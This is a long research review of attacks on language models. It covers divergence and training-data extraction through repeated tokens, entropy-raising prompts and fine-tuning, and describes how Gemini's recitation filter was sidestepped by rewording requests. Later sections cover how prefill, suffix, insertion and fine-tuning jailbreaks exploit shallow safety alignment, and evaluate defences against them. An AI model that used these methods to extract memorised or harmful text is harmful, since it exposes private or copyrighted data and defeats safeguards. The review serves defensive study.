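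Yona and colleagues showed that the cluster attack produces false sinks in LLaMA-2, but they did not measure how often it makes the model diverge or reveal training data, so its effectiveness is unknown. They also found that the first layer's exact behaviour was specific to LLaMA-2, so other models may not have the same kind of groups.

The dilution argument might still explain an oddity in the repeat-a-word attack. It accounts fairly well for why longer words did not make ChatGPT diverge, because the average over a run of alternating tokens contains two different values and does not match either token standing alone. Dropbox's engineers did find two-token sequences that worked. These may have been pairs that the first layer handles alike, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

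### Editing the sink neurons

Deleting the sink neurons would be the simplest repair, but it would also remove the sink on the first token, which could damage the model's output. Su and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed three of a model's 6,144 expert sub-networks, the ones that produced its most extreme activations. The attention sinks collapsed, and the model began to write repetitive, uninformative text.

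Yona and colleagues designed an edit that leaves the first token alone. When the model reads a prompt, the edit records the sink neuron's output for the second token, which normally does not activate the neuron. It then uses that output for every later token, both in the prompt and in the text the model generates. The first token can still become a sink, but the neuron can no longer inflate any other token. The method relies on the second token being an ordinary one. The published version for LLaMA-2 changes one of the model's two sink neurons.

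This kind of repair should generalise further than a filter because it does not depend on how the prompt is worded. In principle, it blocks repeated words, the cluster attack, and any other exploit that works by activating the same neuron.

Yona and colleagues' only evidence that the edit works is a few sample responses to repetitive prompts from before and after it. They give no attack success rate for either exploit. They also acknowledge that the edit does not fully remove the weakness to repetition that Barbero and colleagues identified. The average over a long run of repeated tokens still converges, so an edited model may still miscount them.

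Yona and colleagues checked for side effects more thoroughly, running five standard benchmarks on LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and Mistral before and after the edit. The largest change was in LLaMA-1's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. That score fell from 31.21 to 29.38. LLaMA-2 improved slightly on four of the five benchmarks, while Mistral got worse on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points.

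Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two LLaMA models, whose scores moved in both directions, but Mistral's average loss of about 0.7 points looks more like a small but real drop in performance. The team gave no margins of error and no results for Llama-3. The tests are also mostly short questions, so they would reveal little about the effect on long documents. Sun and colleagues give some reason to check this, since they found that full stops and line breaks can also become inflated in ordinary text. The edit would suppress those sinks along with the false ones, and nobody seems to have tested whether that matters.

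The account also leaves unclear how false sinks lead to leaked training data, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. To show that leaks can happen in an open model, they gave Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, a prompt with 50 repeats of a short word. It produced a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases a web page in its training data. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since the match is not verbatim and a model could easily write a general description of 3D printing without memorising that page.

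### Whether models need sinks

If sinks serve no essential purpose, developers could build models without them, and a long run of repeated tokens would have no sink neurons to activate. The survey by Su and colleagues presents several explanations of what sinks do. The best-supported one is that a sink lets an attention head contribute nothing when no token is relevant. Another is that sinks limit how much information tokens exchange, which keeps their representations from becoming too similar in the deeper layers. Both can be true, because a head that contributes nothing also mixes in nothing from other tokens.

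If the first explanation is right and heads use sinks only as a way to do nothing, a model with a more direct way to do nothing should not develop them. A gate, which is a learned control that can reduce a head's output to near zero, provides one. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without gates. A separate gate for each head, computed from the current token's activation, cut the share of heads that treat the first token as a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. Gates that did not depend on the current activation left most of the sinks in place.

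Training data also affects attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained their models by scoring them only on tokens with at least about a thousand others before them, the share of sink heads fell to 13.0%, again with no change in perplexity. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words in short texts. However, the largest activation grew about tenfold to 38,470, so reducing the number of sinks does not necessarily reduce inflation.

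Some researchers dispute that the softmax is the root cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to a layer that inflates the first token's activations. An intervention at that layer made attention more balanced but did not eliminate the sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found that the first token is similarly dominant in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention. But Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different form of normalisation that had hardly any inflation, and 61.0% of its heads still used the first token as a sink. Inflation therefore seems to be how current models usually create a sink, and a model that cannot use it may learn another way. Training a model without inflated activations might not be enough to fix the problem with repetition, because a different way of marking the first token could have the same flaw.

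Some developers have already released models with alternatives to sinks. Su and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. Developers generally have to train a model with these designs from the start, which is a practical drawback when the goal is to repair an existing model. The neuron edit takes much less compute because it works on a finished model.

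Other new designs keep the sink. Sun and colleagues found the same first-token process in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as in Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace most of their attention layers with a kind that needs less compute, and found that inflated activations still gathered at sink positions such as the first token and the first full stop. Neither study tested long repetition, so models that share the process may not be equally vulnerable to it.

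Nobody seems to have published a test of long repetition on a gated model. Such a model should have little or no inflation for long repetition to trigger, so it might well avoid this form of divergence. But a gate only scales a head's output after the softmax has averaged the values. The repeated tokens would still outweigh the prompt in that average, so a gated model could suffer the collapse that Barbero and colleagues described.

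## Why a diverging model recites its training data

False attention sinks may explain why a model stops repeating a word, but they don't explain what it writes next. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) asked the base model Llama 2 70B to repeat a token in 500 different prompts, and it diverged on 78% of them. Yet in their count of successful extractions, repetition produced verbatim training text in only one of 500 attempts (0.2%).

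When Nasr and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, 9.64% of its answers contained memorised text. The model therefore had both vulnerabilities behind the ChatGPT attack, yet repetition extracted almost nothing from it. Something else must affect whether a diverging model recites its training data or produces nonsense.

### Entropy before the recitation

Ko and colleagues compared the model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, in responses that kept repeating, responses that diverged into meaningless text and responses that diverged into training data. In their published example of the last type, entropy rose and stayed high for a stretch of tokens before the model began to recite Psalm 23. They reported that other responses sometimes had raised entropy too, but it was usually lower and did not last as long.

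One successful recitation is weak evidence, so the team also measured entropy in two other attacks. When they prompted models with random tokens, the entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 6.10 bits in runs without one. When they fine-tuned models and prompted them with Wikipedia snippets, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits.

The gap for random tokens is small. An entropy of 6.64 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 100 equally likely tokens, and 6.10 bits to choosing among about 69. The comparison is also uneven, because the figures for runs without recitation come from the first five tokens of the answer, while a memorised passage can begin much later. A better control would be the moments when a model changed subject without reciting anything.

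Ko and colleagues don't explain in detail why uncertainty should lead to recitation, but the way models generate text suggests a reason. When the entropy is high, the model may start almost any kind of text. If its next few tokens happen to match part of a memorised passage, each following token becomes nearly certain, so the model is unlikely to leave the passage. If this is right, high entropy may partly be a sign that a new text is starting, since the first words of an unrelated document are hard to predict.

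### Raising the entropy on purpose

To test whether uncertainty contributes to recitation, Ko and colleagues wrote a program to search for short strings of tokens that were as unpredictable to the model as possible. They compared these strings with other prompts on three base models. The table gives the percentage of 500 attempts that produced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| Prompt | LLaMA 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
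|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia snippet | 7.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Random tokens | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Entropy-raising string | 16.0 | 22.2 | 6.0 |

For Llama 2 70B, 111 attempts succeeded with entropy-raising strings and 54 with random tokens, a difference far too large to be chance. The researchers changed the prompts themselves, so the result shows that the change in prompts caused the models to recite more. It is still uncertain whether the entropy was the reason.

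The program raised the entropy of the model's predictions across the prompt, whereas the original observation was about entropy in the model's output. Ko and colleagues reported output entropy only for the other attacks, so it is unclear whether raising entropy across the prompt also raises it in the output. The strings might also work for another reason, such as containing fragments that resemble badly scraped web pages, which models tend to have memorised.

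The Wikipedia results also fit the theory poorly. Snippets of ordinary English are presumably much easier to predict than random tokens, but they extracted nearly as much text from the two Llama models as random tokens did, and slightly more from OLMo. The evidence is mixed on whether the uncertainty has to be sustained. When the team raised the entropy only for the token after the prompt, the rate fell to 18.4% on Llama 2 70B and 2.4% on OLMo, but rose slightly to 16.4% on LLaMA 1.

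Ko and colleagues think sustained high entropy is necessary for recitation, at least when an attacker wants any training data rather than a specific passage, but not sufficient, since a model can be very uncertain and still write nonsense. Even with that restriction, the claim that it is necessary seems too strong, given how few successes they measured and how weak the controls were. The claim would certainly be false of recitation in general, because a model given the opening of a memorised passage can continue it with no reason to be uncertain. I think the results show, at most, that uncertainty makes recitation more likely in a base model that has no particular text to continue.

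### What happens in aligned models

Repetition extracted nothing from the three aligned Llama models that Ko and colleagues tested. They then combined entropy-raising strings with further training on questions paired with the wrong answers, which was meant to weaken the models' alignment and confuse them. This combination extracted verbatim text in 3.0% of attempts on Llama 2-Chat 70B, 6.0% on Llama 3-Instruct 70B and 2.8% on Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B.

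Most of that gain probably came from the training. On Llama 2-Chat without the training, entropy-raising strings and random tokens each succeeded in 1.2% of attempts. With the training, the rates were 3.0% and 2.4%, a difference of three outputs in 500. The evidence that raising entropy helps is therefore much weaker for aligned models than for base models. The team also sent their prompts without the usual chat layout, which users of hosted chatbots generally can't do.

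The paper's headline rates for the two Llama 3 models are higher, at 18.8% and 10.6%, because they allow up to ten mismatched tokens. Some of these near matches are clearly recitation, such as an encyclopedia entry about a film with a few words changed. Others are harder to judge. In one, the model produced a page from a software download site with a different program name, date and file size. The model had evidently learned the site's template, but not necessarily any particular page.

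### Fine-tuning brings back recall

The fine-tuning attack by Nasr and colleagues trained models out of their chatbot behaviour rather than confusing them. It used 1,000 examples of continuing a text from its first few tokens. One version used ordinary documents from The Pile, and the other used passages the team had already extracted from ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained memorised text when the models were prompted with Wikipedia snippets.

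| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 10.23 | 23.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 11.49 | 20.46 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.71 |

The team excluded anything that appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the models must have learned the recited text earlier. They also tested GPT-3.5 on extracted passages kept out of fine-tuning. Given the start of a passage, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75% of cases. The ordinary chat model did so in 3.5% of cases on a similar test, so its low rate was mostly due to alignment suppressing the text rather than removing it.

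Training on extracted passages worked better than training on ordinary documents, perhaps because it made the models more likely to produce text they had memorised. Llama 2-Chat still recited much less than the base version of Llama 2. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the chat model contains further memorised text that is difficult to extract, but alignment training may also have erased some.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, restored recall with a task that a writing-assistant company might use. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then prompted them with summaries of books left out of that training, without including any passages from those books. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

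The paper reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but its measure is generous. The researchers generated 100 answers for each excerpt and counted a word as covered if any answer included it in a match of at least five words. GPT-4o covered an average of 7.36% of a book before fine-tuning. After training on Murakami, the three models covered an average of 48.54% of other authors' books. But 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. Those long matches therefore make up a little under 3% of an average book, though they make up far more of the best-memorised books, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* for GPT-4o.

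Liu and colleagues obtained similar results by training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, while training on machine-written stories had little effect. They conclude that fine-tuning works when its examples overlap with text from pretraining. This is plausible, but machine-written stories also differ from novels in style. Newly written literary fiction, which no model could have seen, would have been a better control.

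Their most convincing experiment used Llama 3.1 405B. Meta has released both the base and the aligned version, so they could measure what the base model recalled instead of guessing, as they had to with ChatGPT. The base model reproduced as much as 92.0% of a book. The aligned version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so most of the base model's recall had survived alignment.

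The models often recited a different part of the book from the one in the summary. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the copied passages longer than 20 words came from elsewhere in the book. These passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning, so an innocent request for a similar scene might produce one. A filter that looks for suspicious prompts would have little to detect in such a request.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a response to the debate over such results, agrees that fine-tuning can surface text memorised earlier, and says it very plausibly could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorisation in frontier models.

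### Extracting books without fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to change a model to extract its training data. For *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers gave four commercial models a sentence or so from the start of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. If a model complied, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers tried many random variations of the request.

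They used a stricter measure than Liu and colleagues, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words in the same order as in the book. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. In most of their other attempts on copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less. As expected, they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training data ended.

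These percentages don't rank the models, since each comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's low figure is also a poor measure of how much it had memorised, because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and starting from later chapters could bring out other memorised text.

None of these extractions required the model to diverge, so fixing divergence would not have prevented them. To prevent both these extractions and the repeat-a-word attack, developers would have to reduce how much the model memorises or stop memorised text from reaching the user.

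### Removing duplicates from the training data

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so developers can remove the extra copies before training, which is called deduplication. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that this made models produce about ten times less memorised text. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), that figure comes from an experiment in which researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on original and deduplicated versions of a web collection, let them generate text without a prompt, and counted exact matches of 50 tokens.

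*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) later found only a slight reduction in memorization in the Pythia models. Their developers had trained them on the deduplicated data for one and a half passes, so the models saw some of the text twice, which may have offset some of the benefit.

Deduplication also misses some of the most heavily repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times but not of those repeated more often, probably because some copies differed enough to escape removal. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that such near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies.

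A model can also memorise text with few or no duplicates, as the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how much better a model predicts a text when its training included that text. Deduplication left most of the highest-scoring examples unaffected, so it might not protect someone's contact details that appear on a single web page.

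Where deduplication works, it should protect against every kind of extraction attack, because a model can't recite text it never memorised. But it has to happen before pretraining, so it can't fix a model that has already been trained.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model forget particular text. A model that has forgotten a passage should not recover it when trained on something else, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes recent studies in which models did. In one, fine-tuning on text about characters from a novel brought back passages that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The relearning text doesn't have to share the forgotten text's topic, and the paper's own experiments suggest that similar sentence structure matters more.

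The same happens with alignment, where the model stops reciting but further training restores its recall. However, poor recall doesn't prove that all the text is still there. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private information in fine-tuned models, doesn't treat a low recovery rate as evidence of either deletion or intact storage. To show that unlearning has removed a passage, developers would at least need to try fine-tuning attacks on the model, and even if those failed, a better attack might work.

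### Blocking output that matches training text

Developers can also leave the memorised text in the model and check its output. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes a system that compares each short run of words with the training data and makes the model choose different tokens whenever it finds a match. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact record that quickly shows whether a phrase is probably in a collection. Because the system ignores the prompt, it could block a recited passage whether the attacker used repetition, fine-tuning or a simple request.

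A filter that requires an exact match will miss passages with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the estimated probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five edits was 0.86. Looser matching would catch more of these copies but would also block more harmless quotations and stock phrases.

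Google uses an output filter of this kind commercially. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. The filter lowered some of their extraction scores but did not stop the attack. For example, it blocked some answers for the history book *Sapiens*, but matches of at least 50 words from the remaining answers still covered 41.6% of the book. The researchers who extracted books without fine-tuning also encountered Gemini's filter, and they largely avoided it by changing their settings and rewording their requests.

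Neither experiment measured how much text would have leaked without the filter, so the filter's success rate is unknown. The filter also protects only the service that Google runs. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without an output filter, and its weights still contain whatever it memorised.

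## Why safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer

Alignment suppresses much of a model's memorised text without removing it, and it has a similar effect on harmful answers. A base model trained on the web can usually continue a set of dangerous instructions. Safety training leaves most of that ability in place and mainly teaches the model to open its answer with a refusal. If the answer opens differently, the model may continue it much as the base model would. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern "shallow safety alignment" and presented systematic evidence for it.

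### What changes between the base and the aligned model

When Qi and colleagues gave models 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then tried these phrases on base models. With no opening added, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answer with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with a longer apology it fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. The web contains plenty of refusals, and people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by raising the probability of a few opening tokens.

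To test whether aligned models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of harmful answers to the same requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The KL penalty in preference training doesn't specify where in an answer the model should change, and in these models most of the change was in the opening.

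Training may have affected tokens later in the answer even if divergence there is low, because divergence is low whenever both models are nearly certain of the same next word. A prefill attack, which supplies the opening of the model's answer, is a more direct test. As the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations from aligned models rose from near zero to over 50%.

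Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its answers. Some commercial services have allowed this too, and in 2024 Anthropic offered prefilling as a way to steer its Claude models. Ordinary chatbot users can't prefill answers, but other attacks can indirectly lead the model to begin its answer with harmful text.

### Other attacks on the opening

In one class of attack, a program searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request. It usually looks only for a string that makes the model open with a phrase of agreement, because the model then tends to supply the rest of the answer by itself. A cruder method is to sample many answers at different temperatures until one doesn't start with a refusal.

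Fine-tuning attacks also largely change the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates amount to fewer than four passes through the examples. The first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and their probabilities moved furthest from those of the original model.

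Shallow alignment is a good explanation of why such different attacks succeed, though Qi and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that it does not account for every vulnerability. A model may also comply because its safety training did not cover the form of the request.

### Why later tokens get little training

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to gaps in the training. People who write example answers don't normally begin an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the language model's own answers. Once the language model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

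Safety training mainly affects the start of a refusal, even though a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens and the model trains on all of them. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the base model can already predict most of a refusal once it has begun.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each token in an example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, then 1 − p is 0.95. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, then 1 − p is only 0.01, so training pushes that word's score up much less.

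Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every positive number ε, there is some position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds both for refusals and for harmful answers to the same requests.

Near-certainty also makes probabilities hard to move. Lyu and colleagues consider how quickly the probability of each token changes when the score of any token in the vocabulary changes. They put these rates in a matrix A and show that the sum of their squares is small when the model is confident:

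$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - p^2 < 2\epsilon$$

Here p, the probability of the expected token, is above 1 − ε. When p is 0.99 or more, the sum is below 0.02. If changes to the model's parameters can alter the scores only at a limited rate, the probabilities at such a position can barely change.

The later tokens of a refusal therefore add little to each training update, and updates from the early tokens have little effect on the probabilities of later tokens. Likewise, if the base model is nearly certain how a harmful answer continues, safety training that acts on the opening will leave that continuation almost unchanged.

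The main theorem extends this from one update to many. After each update, the model's predictions of late tokens may be slightly less certain, which loosens the bound for the next update. Lyu and colleagues prove that the late probabilities still end up within a chosen distance of the base model's if the learning rate is small enough for the number of updates. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It does not cover reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and it assumes that training succeeds on the opening.

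### How certain the base model really is

This argument depends on models being nearly certain of the next token, so Lyu and colleagues measured that certainty. They tested the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. As they expected, the average probability of the next token climbed steeply after the first few positions, but it levelled off at around 0.5.

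An ε of 0.5 is a long way from certainty. The bound on the sum of squares is then 1, which rules nothing out because the sum can never exceed 1. A token's probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as its own score changes. This rate is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, but reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. The theorem still holds at 0.5, but only for gentler training. If the late probabilities may move by at most 0.01, the theorem's limit on the amount of training is about six times tighter at 0.5 than at 0.99.

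Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements don't verify the assumption literally. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where several wordings may be equally good, and that the results support a weaker version of the idea. This is a fair point about whether the model keeps refusing, since a refusal can continue with either "help" or "assist". But it doesn't support the argument about gradients, because training pushes the model towards the exact word in the example even when another word would mean the same.

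Qi and colleagues quote a Llama 2 refusal that is 325 tokens long. As a rough calculation, suppose training pushes on each token by one minus its probability. The first five tokens could then contribute at most 5 to the total push, while the other 320 would contribute 160 if each had a probability of 0.5. For the first five to contribute more than the rest, the later tokens would need an average probability of over 0.98.

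Nearly all refusals open in the same few ways, so their opening tokens push the model in the same direction across training examples. Later wording varies more, so its effects may partly cancel rather than add up. This might explain why training concentrates on the opening even though the base model is unsure of the later words, but it is a conjecture.

Lyu and colleagues did not measure the gradient at each position during safety training. The closest evidence comes from the fine-tuning attack by Qi and colleagues, where the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. That fits the explanation, but the attack was removing alignment rather than creating it.

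### The "incomplete learning" account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues gave another explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (November 2025), seven months before Lyu and colleagues. They also hold that later tokens receive weaker gradients, but they attribute this to position rather than predictability. In their view, a later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient, while an early token benefits from its influence on everything that follows.

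The first of these reasons is doubtful for a transformer, because attention connects any two tokens within a single layer and every token goes through the same number of layers. The second correctly describes how information flows, but the model uses the same parameters at every position, so it isn't clear why this would favour learning about the opening.

To find where learning is incomplete, Bach and colleagues looked for "base-favoured tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They found more of them in answers to harmful requests with a prefilled opening than in answers to harmless requests: 45 against 30 in the first few positions, and 35 against 25 from the fifteenth token on. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves.

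These counts are hard to interpret as signs of missing training. Probabilities must add up to one, so when alignment makes some tokens more likely, others become less likely and count as base-favoured. A high count could just as well mean that training had changed the model a great deal at that position. The counts were highest at the start, where the KL divergence was also highest. The comparison also paired base Llama 3.1 with aligned Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

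Bach and colleagues' experiment with generation is more informative. At every step, they lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to how much the base model preferred it, which exaggerated the changes alignment had already made. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by only one or two points, but the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

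Safety training must therefore have had some effect beyond the opening, even if that effect was too weak to change the answer on its own. The attack in this test supplied only four tokens, so the result is weak evidence about much later positions. The method also requires running two models at once. Bach and colleagues later built the correction into the model's training and report that this reduced attack success by 48–98%.

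Training examples that begin with dozens of tokens of harmful text and then switch to a refusal can test the two accounts against each other. If position weakens the gradient, the model should learn little from such a late switch. It should learn a lot if predictability matters instead, because the base model would hardly ever expect the switch. Models do learn from such examples, which favours the explanation by Lyu and colleagues, at least in its softer form.

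### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed a repair, usually called deep alignment, that trains models on harmful requests paired with answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. This training made aligned models differ more from their base models later in harmful answers. It also made them more resistant to prefilling, adversarial suffixes and repeated sampling.

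Lyu and colleagues devised the insertion attack to test how far this protection extends. The attack lets the answer begin as a normal refusal, then inserts a short piece of harmful text at a random point, and the model has to continue from there. Protecting the opening doesn't stop the attack, because the opening is already a refusal. Insertions succeeded over 75% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B.

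The researchers compared three repairs by further training versions of Llama 2 7B Chat on the same 256 harmful requests. The first version was trained on ordinary refusals, the second to refuse after a harmful opening of 50 tokens, and the third to refuse after inserted harmful text. For each insertion, a program tried 32 random positions and chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text rather than restart a refusal. The model was then trained to refuse from that point. All three versions were also trained on harmless instructions to preserve their normal behaviour. The ranges in the table cover attacks with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

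| Further training | Success of prefill attacks | Success of insertion attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from prefills | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from insertions | 7–21% | 3–6% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both prefill attacks and insertions. Prefill training clearly generalised to insertions, which exploit the same mechanism. With 50 tokens of harmful text, insertions succeeded 80.4% of the time after ordinary training and 22.3% after prefill training. Lyu and colleagues describe this transfer as poor, which seems too harsh, although insertions still succeeded often enough for an attacker to exploit them easily.

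Protection against prefills also weakened as the harmful text grew longer. After prefill training, the attack success rate rose from 9.0% with 50-token prefills, the length used in training, to 20.9% with 100-token prefills. Training on insertions protected no better against long prefills.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained on insertions resisted short prefills about as well as the model trained on prefills, and it resisted long ones better. On Gemma 2 9B, it did worse at every length, with prefills succeeding 14–29% of the time compared with 7–23% after prefill training. A developer could train on both kinds of example, but these results don't show whether that would protect against a third kind of attack.

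The scoring could overstate how much recovery training helps. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This method counts a harmless change of subject as a successful attack and a refusal followed by harmful text as a failed one. Because recovery training teaches models to produce refusal phrases, some of the measured improvement may reflect a change in wording rather than a reduction in harmful text.

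Lyu and colleagues also tested four standard attacks that change only the prompt. Adversarial suffixes succeeded 34.5% of the time against the original Llama 2 7B Chat and 2.5% of the time after insertion training. The other three attacks fell from less than 8% to 1% or less. These results are encouraging because none of the attacks writes into the model's answer. But the trained model was compared only with the original, so the improvement could come from extra safety training in general rather than from the insertions. Lyu and colleagues also don't report false-refusal rates, and a model that refused nearly everything would score well on all these tests.

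Preference training can also affect later tokens in an answer without examples of recovery. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces its training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged version also made the models more resistant to prefill attacks. Since 3.3 is well above zero, even standard DPO had some effect on later tokens.

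Prateek Mittal, who worked on the original study, thinks deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient, according to Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*. Later tests support his view that it isn't sufficient. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a deeply aligned version of Gemma 2 9B with 100 tokens of harmful prefill. The model refused to continue about 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of further training on ordinary, harmless instructions. Deep alignment also didn't help Gemma resist one kind of automatically written adversarial prompt, which succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% on the unmodified model.

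### Restarting the model's turn

In safety training, refusals usually come directly after the marker that opens the model's turn. Any-Depth Alignment uses this pattern without changing the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often made the model refuse, as it would at the start of a new reply.

In the simpler version of the method, the software pauses at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, and copies the answer so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the real answer.

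The second version passes the activation at the inserted marker to a linear probe, without having the model write anything. The probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained it on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and it classified over 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. Probes on the last word of the answer were consistently less accurate.

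The activations therefore carry information about harm that the model doesn't use when it continues its answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of an innate sense of safety. A more modest explanation is that the activations encode what the text is about, as they do for many subjects, and the probe learned which subjects to flag. Running the same probe on base models would help show how much of the signal comes from safety training.

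For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues needed harmful answers much longer than most models will write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to produce answers averaging over 3,500 tokens. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B after the first 500 tokens of such an answer. The refusal rates are ranges over four sets of harmful requests. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

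| Defence | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, restarting | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
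| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

Deep alignment made a large difference even at this depth, but it still failed about half the time. Restarting the turn worked much better and required no training, though asking the model about its own answer caught more harmful text but raised more false alarms. The probe caught the most harmful text and raised the fewest false alarms.

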